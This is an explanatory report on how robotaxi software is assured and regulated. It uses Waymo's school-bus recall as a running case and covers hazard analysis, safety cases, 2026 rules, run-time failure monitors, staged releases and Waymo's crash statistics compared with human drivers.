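The analysts start with the loss they want to prevent, an injured child, and the hazard that could lead to it, a car moving past a school bus while children may be crossing. They then draw the control loop. The driving software sends commands to the brakes and motor, these change the car's position relative to the bus, and the cameras and lidar send data about the new situation back to the software. The software chooses its next command using its model of the street, which includes whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its signals are on and whether it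 is about to leave. In a second loop, the software sends a question to a remote agent, who sends back an answer.

A command can be unsafe in four ways, which the analysts go through for each command.

| How the command goes wrong | "Stop" | "Resume" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The car drives past the bus without stopping | The car stays put after the bus has left and blocks an ambulance |
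| Given when harmful | The car stops on a crosswalk, and children walk around it into traffic | The car resumes while the stop arm is out |
| Too early or too late | The car stops only when it is level with the bus door | The car resumes when the arm folds, but a child is still crossing |
| Too short or too long | The car stops, then creeps forward | The car keeps going after the arm swings out again |

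The last step is to identify what could cause each unsafe command and write requirements that would prevent it. For "resume while the stop arm is out", the result might look like this.

| Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A passing truck hides the arm | After detecting an extended arm, the software treats it as extended until it detects that the arm has folded or the bus has gone |
| The software reads an unfamiliar light pattern as "off" | The software recognises the signals of every type of bus in the area, and treats unclear signals as active |
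| The software predicts that the bus is about to leave | A prediction alone never releases the car |
| Another function tells the car to clear the way | Waiting for a school bus takes priority over keeping out of its way |
| A remote agent wrongly answers that the signals are off | A second agent must confirm the answer |
| Other cars pass the bus, and a planner trained on human driving follows them | The software does not treat other drivers' behaviour as evidence that it may go |

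Each requirement suggests a test. For the hidden arm, engineers could simulate a truck that blocks the camera's view for three seconds and check that the car stays where it is. Requirements can also conflict. A car that waits for a bus no matter what may block an ambulance, so the analysts have to decide whether the car may ever move and how far.

### What the analysts have to imagine

The hazard and the unsafe commands are easy to identify. Each of the two commands can go wrong in four ways, and an analyst who knows traffic law can work out most of these eight cases without knowing anything about neural networks.

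STPA has no such grid for causes. It prompts analysts to consider missing information, an inaccurate model of the street and conflicting commands, but they still have to think of the particular truck, light pattern or software feature. The table of causes was also written with hindsight. The function that clears the way comes from Waymo's recall notice, and the mistaken remote agent comes from the NTSB's account of the January event, so including them doesn't show that a team would have listed them in July 2025.

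How analysts draw the control loop largely determines whether they notice the conflict between waiting for a bus and making way for it. A diagram that shows the planner as a single box has only one command going to the brakes, so the conflict is hidden. Drawing each driving feature as its own box shows both commands, and an analyst can ask which takes priority. An end-to-end network may have no separate features to draw. Analysts can still list what the car must never do, but their search for causes may end at the network's command to resume, without identifying a fault that engineers could repair.

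Analysts who noticed the conflict could have added a rule that waiting always takes priority. This rule would have prevented the failure whatever activated the other function, provided the software recognised the bus and its signals. The most useful result of a hazard analysis may therefore be a rule that blocks a dangerous outcome, rather than a full list of the ways it could happen.

Koopman expects end-to-end learning to have particular trouble with rare situations that have their own traffic rules. A stop sign, for example, means different things on a post, on a school bus and in a crossing guard's hand. He does not claim that this difficulty caused Waymo's failures. He recommends that companies make a special effort, early in a design, to test how their cars handle school buses, because trouble there would warn them of similar trouble elsewhere.

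### How complete such analyses are

No published study appears to have compared a robotaxi company's hazard analysis with the failures its fleet later had. Such a study would need a dated copy of the analysis, a list of later failures, and independent judges to decide which entries had predicted which failures. The judges would have to score kinds of failure and triggers separately, because an entry such as "fails to yield to a pedestrian" matches so many crashes that counting each match as a correct prediction would make almost any analysis look complete.

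Research on the completeness of testing is nearly as scarce. Song and colleagues selected only one paper on it from 159 search results. Companies could compare their own hazard analyses with their failure logs, since they hold both, but a company whose analysis had missed most of its failures would have little incentive to publish the result.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, and a safety case is the company's argument that it has dealt with those hazards. The main claim of a safety case might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to children near school buses. The company divides this claim into narrower ones and must support each with evidence. For example, it might claim that the car recognises a stopped bus, that the car stays stopped, and that remote agents do not wrongly tell the car to move.

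Suppose the company stages 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses and the car remains stopped every time. The company could then be 95 per cent confident that the car fails in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such encounters (3 divided by 1,000). If the fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a week (an invented figure, though Waymo speaks of thousands), that limit would still allow 15 violations a week. To claim fewer than one a week with the same confidence, the company would need 15,000 encounters without a failure. Reporting only "1,000 successful tests" might make the evidence seem much stronger than it is.

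A good safety case also includes reasons why it might be wrong. There may be direct evidence against a claim, such as a video of a car driving around a bus. The supporting evidence may be faulty, for instance because a test engineer marked a violation as a pass. Or it may be sound but fail to support the claim, because every test used the same model of bus or last month's software. Whoever writes the safety case has to answer each doubt or leave it in the document as an open problem.

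UL 4600, a standard published in 2020 by the US safety organisation UL, covers how to build and assess a safety case for a driverless vehicle. Koopman was its principal author. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and a company must address each relevant entry or explain why it does not apply. It does not set a pass mark or a number of test miles. The lists mean that analysts don't have to think of every problem themselves, but they include only problems that somebody has already identified.

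ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from late 2024, adapts the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Engineers following it state what a learned component must achieve and set requirements for its training data. They might require images of stop arms from the front and the back, in rain and at dusk. In one of their questions in Song and colleagues' study, the carmaker's staff went further, treating the data itself as the requirement ("Data is requirement") and concluding that engineers need to test its quality. Better data should produce a better network, but it does not prove that the network meets its requirements.

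*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo decides whether a system is ready. Waymo applies separate methods to the hardware, the driving behaviour and the company's operations. Reviewers consider the results together, use their judgement about where the cars will drive, and approve the system if they find no unreasonable risk. After release, Waymo monitors whether the cars meet the measures the approval relied on. The August 2025 release presumably went through some version of this process. Because the decision rests partly on judgement, outsiders cannot use published figures to repeat it and find where the review went wrong.

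### Objections and replies

Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, which had been written recently when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. A robotaxi company with millions of miles of safe driving could easily make the same assumption about a new software release.

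The company also chooses which tests to run and which results to include. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, which can help, but how much depends on what the reviewers can see and how long they have. Exponent, for instance, had too little time to evaluate all of Cruise's relevant software. A reviewer who sees only a summary can check whether the argument makes sense, but cannot discover a failed test that the company left out.

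Arguments about learned components are weaker still, because they depend mostly on tests, and retraining can make the results outdated. In Song and colleagues' study, staff at the carmaker gave a rating of 3.8 out of 5 to the question of how to reuse safety evidence when networks and software change quickly.

UL 4600's main answer is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether an assumption in the safety case still holds. Suppose the case assumes that the car wrongly starts moving again at no more than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. If the fleet encounters 5,000 stopped buses a week, engineers should expect at most one such error every two weeks on average. The chance of three or more in one week is at most about 1.4 per cent if the assumption holds, so three would be a good reason to reopen the case, even if nobody was hurt. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district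 was recording about 1.5 violations a week involving its own buses alone.

Such an indicator might have alerted Waymo before the district's lawyer did, but only if staff had recognised the early events promptly. An indicator also works only for assumptions that somebody has written down, and it gives no results until the cars are driving.

### What the law requires in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited and show that their test methods are credible and that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

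The rules come in two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that both rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

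Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, shows how general the requirements are. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft sets no numerical performance limits, but authorities may demand audits, demonstrations or more tests. Two authorities could therefore read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), guidance meant to prevent such disagreements was still a draft in the spring, with a revised version due in September.

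UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption. That seems early for Regulation 185, because the underlying agreement normally gives countries six months to object. The European Union can adopt UN regulations either as requirements for approval or as alternatives to its own legislation (European Commission, 2025). Under its own 2022 regulation, authorities already audit a manufacturer's safety management and examine its safety evidence before they approve a driverless vehicle.

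In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a similar approval scheme that uses the safety of careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to later regulations, and the government has planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

The United States voted for the UN rules, but no federal law requires a company to submit a safety case before it puts driverless cars on the road. According to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA would have to write its own regulation to give the UN text legal force. Two days after the vote, the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing driverless vehicles, and proposed new brake rules for cars without pedals. These rules would still limit stopping distances, but NHTSA treats whether a car brakes "appropriately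 given a specific driving scenario" as a separate question, so a car could meet the brake standard and still fail to brake for a child.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would require manufacturers to produce a safety case. PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as still in committee. Smart Cities Dive reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the draft because companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to the government. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the bill would also stop states from restricting the introduction of a system whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. Together, these provisions could keep a state from restricting a system even if no regulator has read its safety case.

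California does require companies to describe their safety case. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These test miles are weak evidence of safety on their own. If a car drove all 100,000 miles without a crash, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it crashes less than once per 33,000 miles. That maximum rate is about 16 times the reported crash rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers.

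Much therefore depends on how well the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) examines the safety case. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department says that companies must describe how their evidence supports the case but need not submit all of the evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". It also dropped the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because companies have to keep refining the case for as long as the system exists. The department may consult outside experts, but they are unlikely to find a missing or misleading test result from a description alone.

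According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), seven kinds of change require a company to modify its permit and meet new demands for mileage and safety-case evidence. Its examples are changes to the level of automation and to the days of operation. An update to how the software predicts other road users' intentions, like the one behind Waymo's school bus recall, need not involve either.

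Federal rules may eventually depend more on tests than on safety cases. Sidley points out that US law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and "no unreasonable risk" is neither. The administration is working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, and NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on repeatable tests of driving skills, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In November, NHTSA was still preparing a December workshop on regulation and the status of its guidance, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

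Koopman favours federal tests of how self-driving cars handle situations such as stopped school buses, red lights, crosswalks and rail crossings. He accepts that a road test cannot prove a car safe, but argues it would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give regulators firmer grounds for a recall.

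## Warnings during driving, gradual release and fleet records

A safety case covers the failures that a company has thought of before its cars carry passengers. Once the cars are on the road, an onboard program may warn of trouble a few seconds ahead. The company can also expose fewer people to a new fault by releasing software gradually. The fleet's record shows how often failures occur.

### Alarms for unfamiliar images

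A run-time monitor is a separate program that watches a system while it drives and warns when failure is likely, even if nobody knows the cause. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor called SelfOracle, which is based on the idea that a driving network is least dependable when an image is unlike those it was trained on. SelfOracle contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each camera image and then tries to rebuild it. Because the autoencoder has learned only from normal driving, it rebuilds a sunny road well and a road in heavy rain badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.

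The monitor raises an alarm when the error, averaged over the last several frames, passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by fitting a curve to the errors from normal driving and choosing what share of normal images may trigger an alarm. In their example, the average error is about 0.038, and a share of 1 per cent gives a threshold of about 0.065.

The researchers tested SelfOracle in a simulator with three networks that steer a car along a track. The networks had learned to drive in good conditions, and the tests added rain, fog, snow and darkness. SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of the collisions and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. At the top speed of 30 mph, a car covers 80 metres in six seconds.

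The results for one of the three networks show the downside of a stricter threshold. The researchers divided the drives into short stretches and counted how many had a correct alarm, a false alarm or no alarm.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 149 of 196 | 107 of 196 |
| False alarms in bad weather or darkness | 304 | 183 |
| Share of those alarms that were right | 33 per cent | 37 per cent |
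| False alarm rate in normal conditions | 4.2 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

Even with the stricter threshold, nearly two alarms in three were false, although these simulations were designed to make the car fail.

SelfOracle can also miss failures caused by a software change, because it reacts only to unusual images. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how the car behaved near school buses, but a school bus on a clear day looked the same as before. A monitor trained on earlier drives past school buses would have had no unusual image to detect.

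### Alarms from inside the network

A monitor that reads the driving network's internal values might catch faults of this kind. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses attention maps, a type of saliency map. On a normal road, the map highlights the edges of the lane. Shortly before a failure, some of the highlighting may move to the background. ThirdEye turns each map into a single number, such as its average brightness or how much it has changed since the last frame, and raises an alarm if the number is unusual.

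In more than 70 simulations with over 350 failures, ThirdEye predicted up to 98 per cent of the failures, up to three seconds ahead. It found about 30 per cent more failures than SelfOracle. The gain was largest, at 85 per cent, for networks with deliberately introduced faults, which is consistent with SelfOracle missing failures that begin in the network rather than the weather. ThirdEye can work as long as the maps look different before a failure, even if they don't correctly explain the steering. But the tests used simple driving networks that followed a lane using a camera, and a robotaxi's software can fail in far more ways.

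*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also tries to prevent the failure. The researchers extracted driving models' internal predictions about nearby vehicles and compared those made shortly before a collision with those from the rest of the drive. They then altered the predictions to see whether the car would avoid the collision. With a model trained to copy recorded driving, this worked in 28 of 43 cases, including 20 of the 23 that required a change of route but only 4 of the 15 that required the car to speed up. With a model trained by trial and reward, it worked in 12 of the 21 cases that required a change of route. However, the researchers already knew that these drives would end in a collision, whereas a monitor on the road has to pick out the few dangerous moments from the ordinary ones.

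A monitor can also use only the movements of the car and other road users, without examining the images or the network. Foresee, which Naziri and Stocco used to select risky moments in simulations, slightly changes the car's recorded speed and turning to check whether a near miss could have been a collision. In a real car, this method would rely on the perception software to locate other road users, so it could not warn of a pedestrian the software had failed to detect.

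### Learning from drivers who took over

The monitors described so far were developed in simulation. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) used recordings of BMW's development cars on public roads to train a network to recognise the camera images and car motion that precede disengagements, including those in which the system switched itself off. The network predicted disengagements seven seconds ahead with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but it also raised false alarms in 20 per cent of the clips in which nothing went wrong.

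Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, explains that the data came from six months of test drives around Munich. The researchers cut out the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and added the same number of ten-second clips from undisturbed driving, for a total of 14 hours. News reports described this as 14 hours of driving with about 2,500 interventions, which would be one every 20 seconds. That rate is too high for the actual drives, because half of the clips were chosen for ending in a disengagement.

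In his thesis, Kuhn added a third source of information, the car's planned paths. In undisturbed driving, the planned path bent by about 25 degrees on his measure. In the last four seconds before a disengagement it bent by more than 45 degrees on average, and the difference was already visible ten seconds ahead. Motion data alone gave 78.8 per cent accuracy, planned paths 79.6 per cent and images 85.1 per cent. Combining all three raised accuracy to 89.1 per cent and predicted over 86 per cent of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with less than 15 per cent false positives. He also describes an earlier study that ran a second steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot. Strong enough disagreement between the two predicted with 90 per cent accuracy that Autopilot would disengage within five seconds.

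TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* acknowledges that the monitor, because it learns from past interventions, can recognise only the kinds of situation it has encountered before. Kuhn's supervisor, Eckehard Steinbach, told Hurley in an interview for *A Warning System for Self-Driving Cars Learns from Failures* that the monitor also misses some situations because they develop too quickly, as when a pedestrian suddenly comes out from between parked cars. A car travelling at 40 km/h can stop in about two seconds, so even a three-second warning would prevent that collision, but there may be nothing to detect three seconds beforehand.

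### One right alarm in 2,350

The monitor would also be far less useful on the road than the BMW clips suggest, because failures are so common in the clips. The table assumes that one ten-second interval in 10,000 on the road precedes a failure. It applies an 85 per cent detection rate and a 20 per cent false-alarm rate to 10,000 intervals of each kind of driving.

| | Half the intervals precede a failure | One interval in 10,000 does |
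|---|---|---|
| Intervals before a failure | 5,000 | 1 |
| Correct alarms | 4,250 | 0.85 on average |
| False alarms | 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 81 per cent | 1 in about 2,350 |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but on the road it has far more chances to raise a false alarm and would do so about every 50 seconds. For half of its alarms to be right, it could raise a false alarm in no more than about one in 12,000 quiet intervals. SelfOracle's stricter threshold comes closer. If its 55 per cent detection rate and 0.3 per cent false alarm rate carried over to real streets, which nobody has shown, one alarm in 56 would be right.

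Whether such a monitor is still useful depends on what the car does when the alarm sounds. Slowing down by a few miles an hour does little harm. Braking to a halt every 50 seconds would make the car undriveable and risk collisions with other vehicles. If the car requested remote assistance each time, it would send 72 requests an hour. An agent who needed ten seconds for each could look after five cars, so a fleet of about 3,900, roughly the number in Waymo's latest recalls, would need nearly 800 agents on duty. Each would answer some 2,350 requests for every one that mattered. People doing such work soon learn to expect false alarms, and a single mistake can send a car past a stopped school bus, as happened with the wrong answer from Michigan.

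False alarms matter much less when the monitor is used to review video after the drive. Engineers cannot watch millions of hours of video, but if they watched only the fifth that the monitor had flagged, they would find 85 per cent of the moments before a failure. For now, a monitor with 20 per cent false alarms is probably better used to select video for review than to warn the car.

### Releasing software in steps

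A company can also limit the harm from unforeseen failures by letting new software drive only a little at first. Before the software drives in public, testers can look for gross weaknesses without putting anyone at risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe this way in simulation and on the Mcity track in Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Testers can rule out software this weak before any road trial. Software that passes might then go through the steps below.

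| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new software runs silently while a person or the old software drives | Decisions that differ from the driver's, on real streets | What those decisions would have led to | Nobody, as far as the new software is concerned |
| The new software drives, and a safety driver can take over | The results of its own decisions | What would have happened if the driver had not taken over | The safety driver and everyone nearby |
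| A small driverless fleet serves a limited area | How the car copes with nobody at the wheel, and how well remote assistance works | Rare failures, and conditions found only elsewhere | Passengers and the public |
| The whole fleet uses it, in more cities | Rarer failures, and the effects of many cars doing the same thing | Failures whose trigger has not yet come up | Many more people, most of whom never chose to take part |

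Running the new release silently might have exposed the school bus fault. The old release would have waited for the bus, while the new one, given the same sensor data, would have proposed to move off. Somebody would still have had to pick out that disagreement from many harmless ones, since good drivers often differ about when to pull out or change lanes. Searching the disagreements for school buses would have been an easy way to find it.

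Silent running can also make the software look better than it is. When the human driver brakes for a pedestrian, the software receives data showing that the car is slowing. A planner that has learned to continue whatever the car is already doing will then propose to brake too. Engineers would discover this fault only once the planner had control, or by comparing its decisions with the driver's in the moment before the car began to slow.

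In tests with a safety driver on board, the software controls the car and has to handle the situations its own decisions create. The safety driver protects people only when paying attention, and in Tempe the driver was not. If the driver does step in, engineers have to rerun the scene in simulation to learn whether the car would have stopped by itself.

The small driverless fleet is the first step that shows how the car performs with no driver to help, but it produces evidence slowly. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. So small a count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles. US vehicles are involved in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, which is within that range, so the first million miles could not show whether the car was better or worse than a human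 driver.

The school bus fault shows how large the first group of cars to receive a release needs to be. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, and its fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the last update. That is roughly one citation every 1.3 million miles. At that rate, 1 per cent of the fleet, driving about 20,000 miles a week, would have taken more than a year to produce one citation, and a tenth of the fleet would have taken nearly seven weeks. Violations that brought no citation might have revealed the fault sooner. A slower release also leaves the rest of the fleet on the old software for longer, and that software may have faults of its own. Waymo sent out its hotfix in stages over 12 days, so some cars kept the fault while they waited for it.

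A gradual release is of little use without rules, fixed in advance, for when to stop. Suppose a company runs a release on some of its cars for three million miles. At Waymo's present rate, it would expect two crashes with injuries. It might decide to withdraw the release after six, because software as safe as the old version would have at least six less than 2 per cent of the time. But a release that doubled the crash rate would reach six only about 21 per cent of the time. Crashes are too rare to be the main criterion, so the rules also need to cover hard braking, near misses and traffic violations. For something that should never happen, such as passing a stopped school bus, one event is enough to justify stopping the release, but only if staff recognise it promptly, and Waymo's staff did not.

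Entering a new city is another step in a gradual release, because the cars meet new streets and drivers even with the same software. Waymo (2026) reported that over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, it had 94 per cent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 86 per cent fewer with injuries than human drivers would have had. These are good signs that its safety carried over. It also reported no crashes with serious injuries there, compared with the 1.2 expected of human drivers. This adds little evidence, since a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 30 per cent of the time.

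### What 271 million miles show

Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough for some comparisons with human drivers to be convincing. According to Waymo's data page, it had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The page compares the fleet's crashes with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from the page's rates and reductions, and the intervals don't account for uncertainty in the benchmark.

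| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction, with 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95 per cent (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82 per cent (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82 per cent (79 to 85) |

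The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order of 2021. Companies that operate an ADS must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, and many with only minor damage. In 41 per cent of the vehicle crashes that Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports seem inconsistent, so hiding an injury crash would be risky.

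However, the order covers crashes, so it does not require companies to report that a car drove past a school bus. It also does not give outsiders the mileage they need to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage and links each crash to NHTSA's report, so other researchers can repeat its calculations, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

Waymo's methods have passed peer review, though reviewers do not normally audit a company's records. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles than human drivers would have had. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a second study, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections.

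Insurance claims offer a partly separate check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so better brakes and automatic braking explain little of the difference.

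### How much depends on the benchmark

The human side of the comparison is less certain than Waymo's. Many crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury benchmark on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent, which doesn't change the conclusion. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly. On the other hand, it counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report that confirms this. It has only three such crashes, so if three of the unconfirmed ones were also serious, the total would double and the reduction would fall to 90 per cent.

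The human benchmark also varies greatly from city to city. Waymo's injury rate differs modestly between San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. Waymo weights each benchmark by where in the city its cars drive, but it cannot adjust for the time of day. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes it the right comparison for measuring how robotaxis affect road safety today, but it does not show whether they are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

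The comparison omits some robotaxi errors. The data page leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had trouble with construction zones. It also leaves out crashes without contact with the Waymo car, because police data also exclude vehicles that made no contact. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, that crash would not appear. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped.

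Waymo's robotaxis have 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes between vehicles per mile than expected of human drivers. Yet these collisions make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183), compared with about 17 per cent of those expected of human drivers, because other types have fallen much further. Intersection crashes, for example, are down from an expected 404 to 15. Someone who looked only at the shares might wrongly conclude that robotaxis have a special problem with front-to-rear collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out this effect, which also limits its own method, because it compares the mix of crashes and not their rates.

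### Deaths and disengagements

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a comparison of deaths, so it does not report them separately. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean three or four deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's count of serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes in the comparison can have been fatal. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the national rate also covers freeways and country roads.

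Waymo offers indirect evidence from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the robotaxi's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many of the deaths that people cause now, but the simulations cannot show how many deaths it might cause in ways that people do not.

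Before companies had many driverless miles, people often compared them by disengagements, which are a poor substitute for a driverless safety record. A study described in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found one accident for every 178 disengagements. In some of the other 177, taking over may have prevented an accident, while others may have been unnecessary. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users described taking over because they felt uncomfortable or did not want to find out whether the car would complete a turn across traffic. Disengagements therefore reflect drivers' trust as well as the car's performance. The count also stops once a company removes the safety driver, which is when the public most needs a measure.

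### Human drivers are opaque too

One could argue that these results are enough without an explanation of how the cars make decisions. A driving examiner can't look inside a learner's head, and nobody can explain in detail how a person recognises a child at the kerb. Society licenses people after a short test and then judges them by their record. By that standard, Waymo's record is good enough to allow its cars on the road. Waymo estimates that, at their present four million miles a week, its cars prevent about one crash with serious injuries every eight days, so insisting on an explanation first would leave more people seriously injured or dead.

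Waymo's safety record has also stayed about the same through many changes of software. Its cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million miles. The reduction was 82 per cent at about 170 million miles, according to Waymo, and is still 82 per cent at 271 million, so the most recent hundred million miles must have gone about as well as the earlier ones. If a release made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, they would now have about 15 injury crashes a week instead of three, and the company would very probably notice within days.

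Robotaxi fleets fail differently from human drivers. People mostly make mistakes one at a time, and a driver who misjudges a school bus in Austin has no effect on a driver in Atlanta. The population of human drivers also changes slowly, so last year's death rate is a good guide to next year's. A robotaxi fleet resembles one driver in thousands of cars at once, and an update may change that driver's habits overnight.

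An invented example shows how a good safety record can hide the risk of many crashes at once. One fleet has ten serious crashes a year, all unrelated. Another has none, except that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that an update will cause 1,000 before engineers can withdraw it. Both average ten crashes a year, but the second fleet has a 95 per cent chance of going five years with no serious crashes. In that case, anyone choosing by past results would prefer it.

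Real faults would rarely cause as many as 1,000 crashes, because a large fleet also reveals a fault sooner. Twice as many cars produce the first ten incidents in half the time. But the harm done between noticing a fault and fixing it grows with the fleet. At four million miles a week, the fleet would now drive 32 million miles, rather than 16 million, in the time it took to fix the school bus fault. Early detection doesn't help when one trigger affects every car at once, as the power cut in San Francisco did.

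Fleet records are therefore a better reply to the first view on ordinary crashes than on rare, shared faults. They are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile, and opacity does not weaken that evidence. But for predicting whether the next update will contain a serious fault, it is better to count releases than miles. If a company had made 50 releases without a serious fault, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 6 per cent of its releases are seriously faulty, using the rule of dividing three by the number of trials. Hundreds of millions of miles of driving would not lower that figure, which also assumes that the company kept developing and testing its releases in the same way.

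On its data page, Waymo describes the crash record as a check made after release, and it uses its safety case to judge whether a new version is safe enough. It combines crashes from all releases in the record because smaller groups would give less certain results. This is a sound way to measure the average, but outsiders cannot count how many releases went well and how many the company had to correct.
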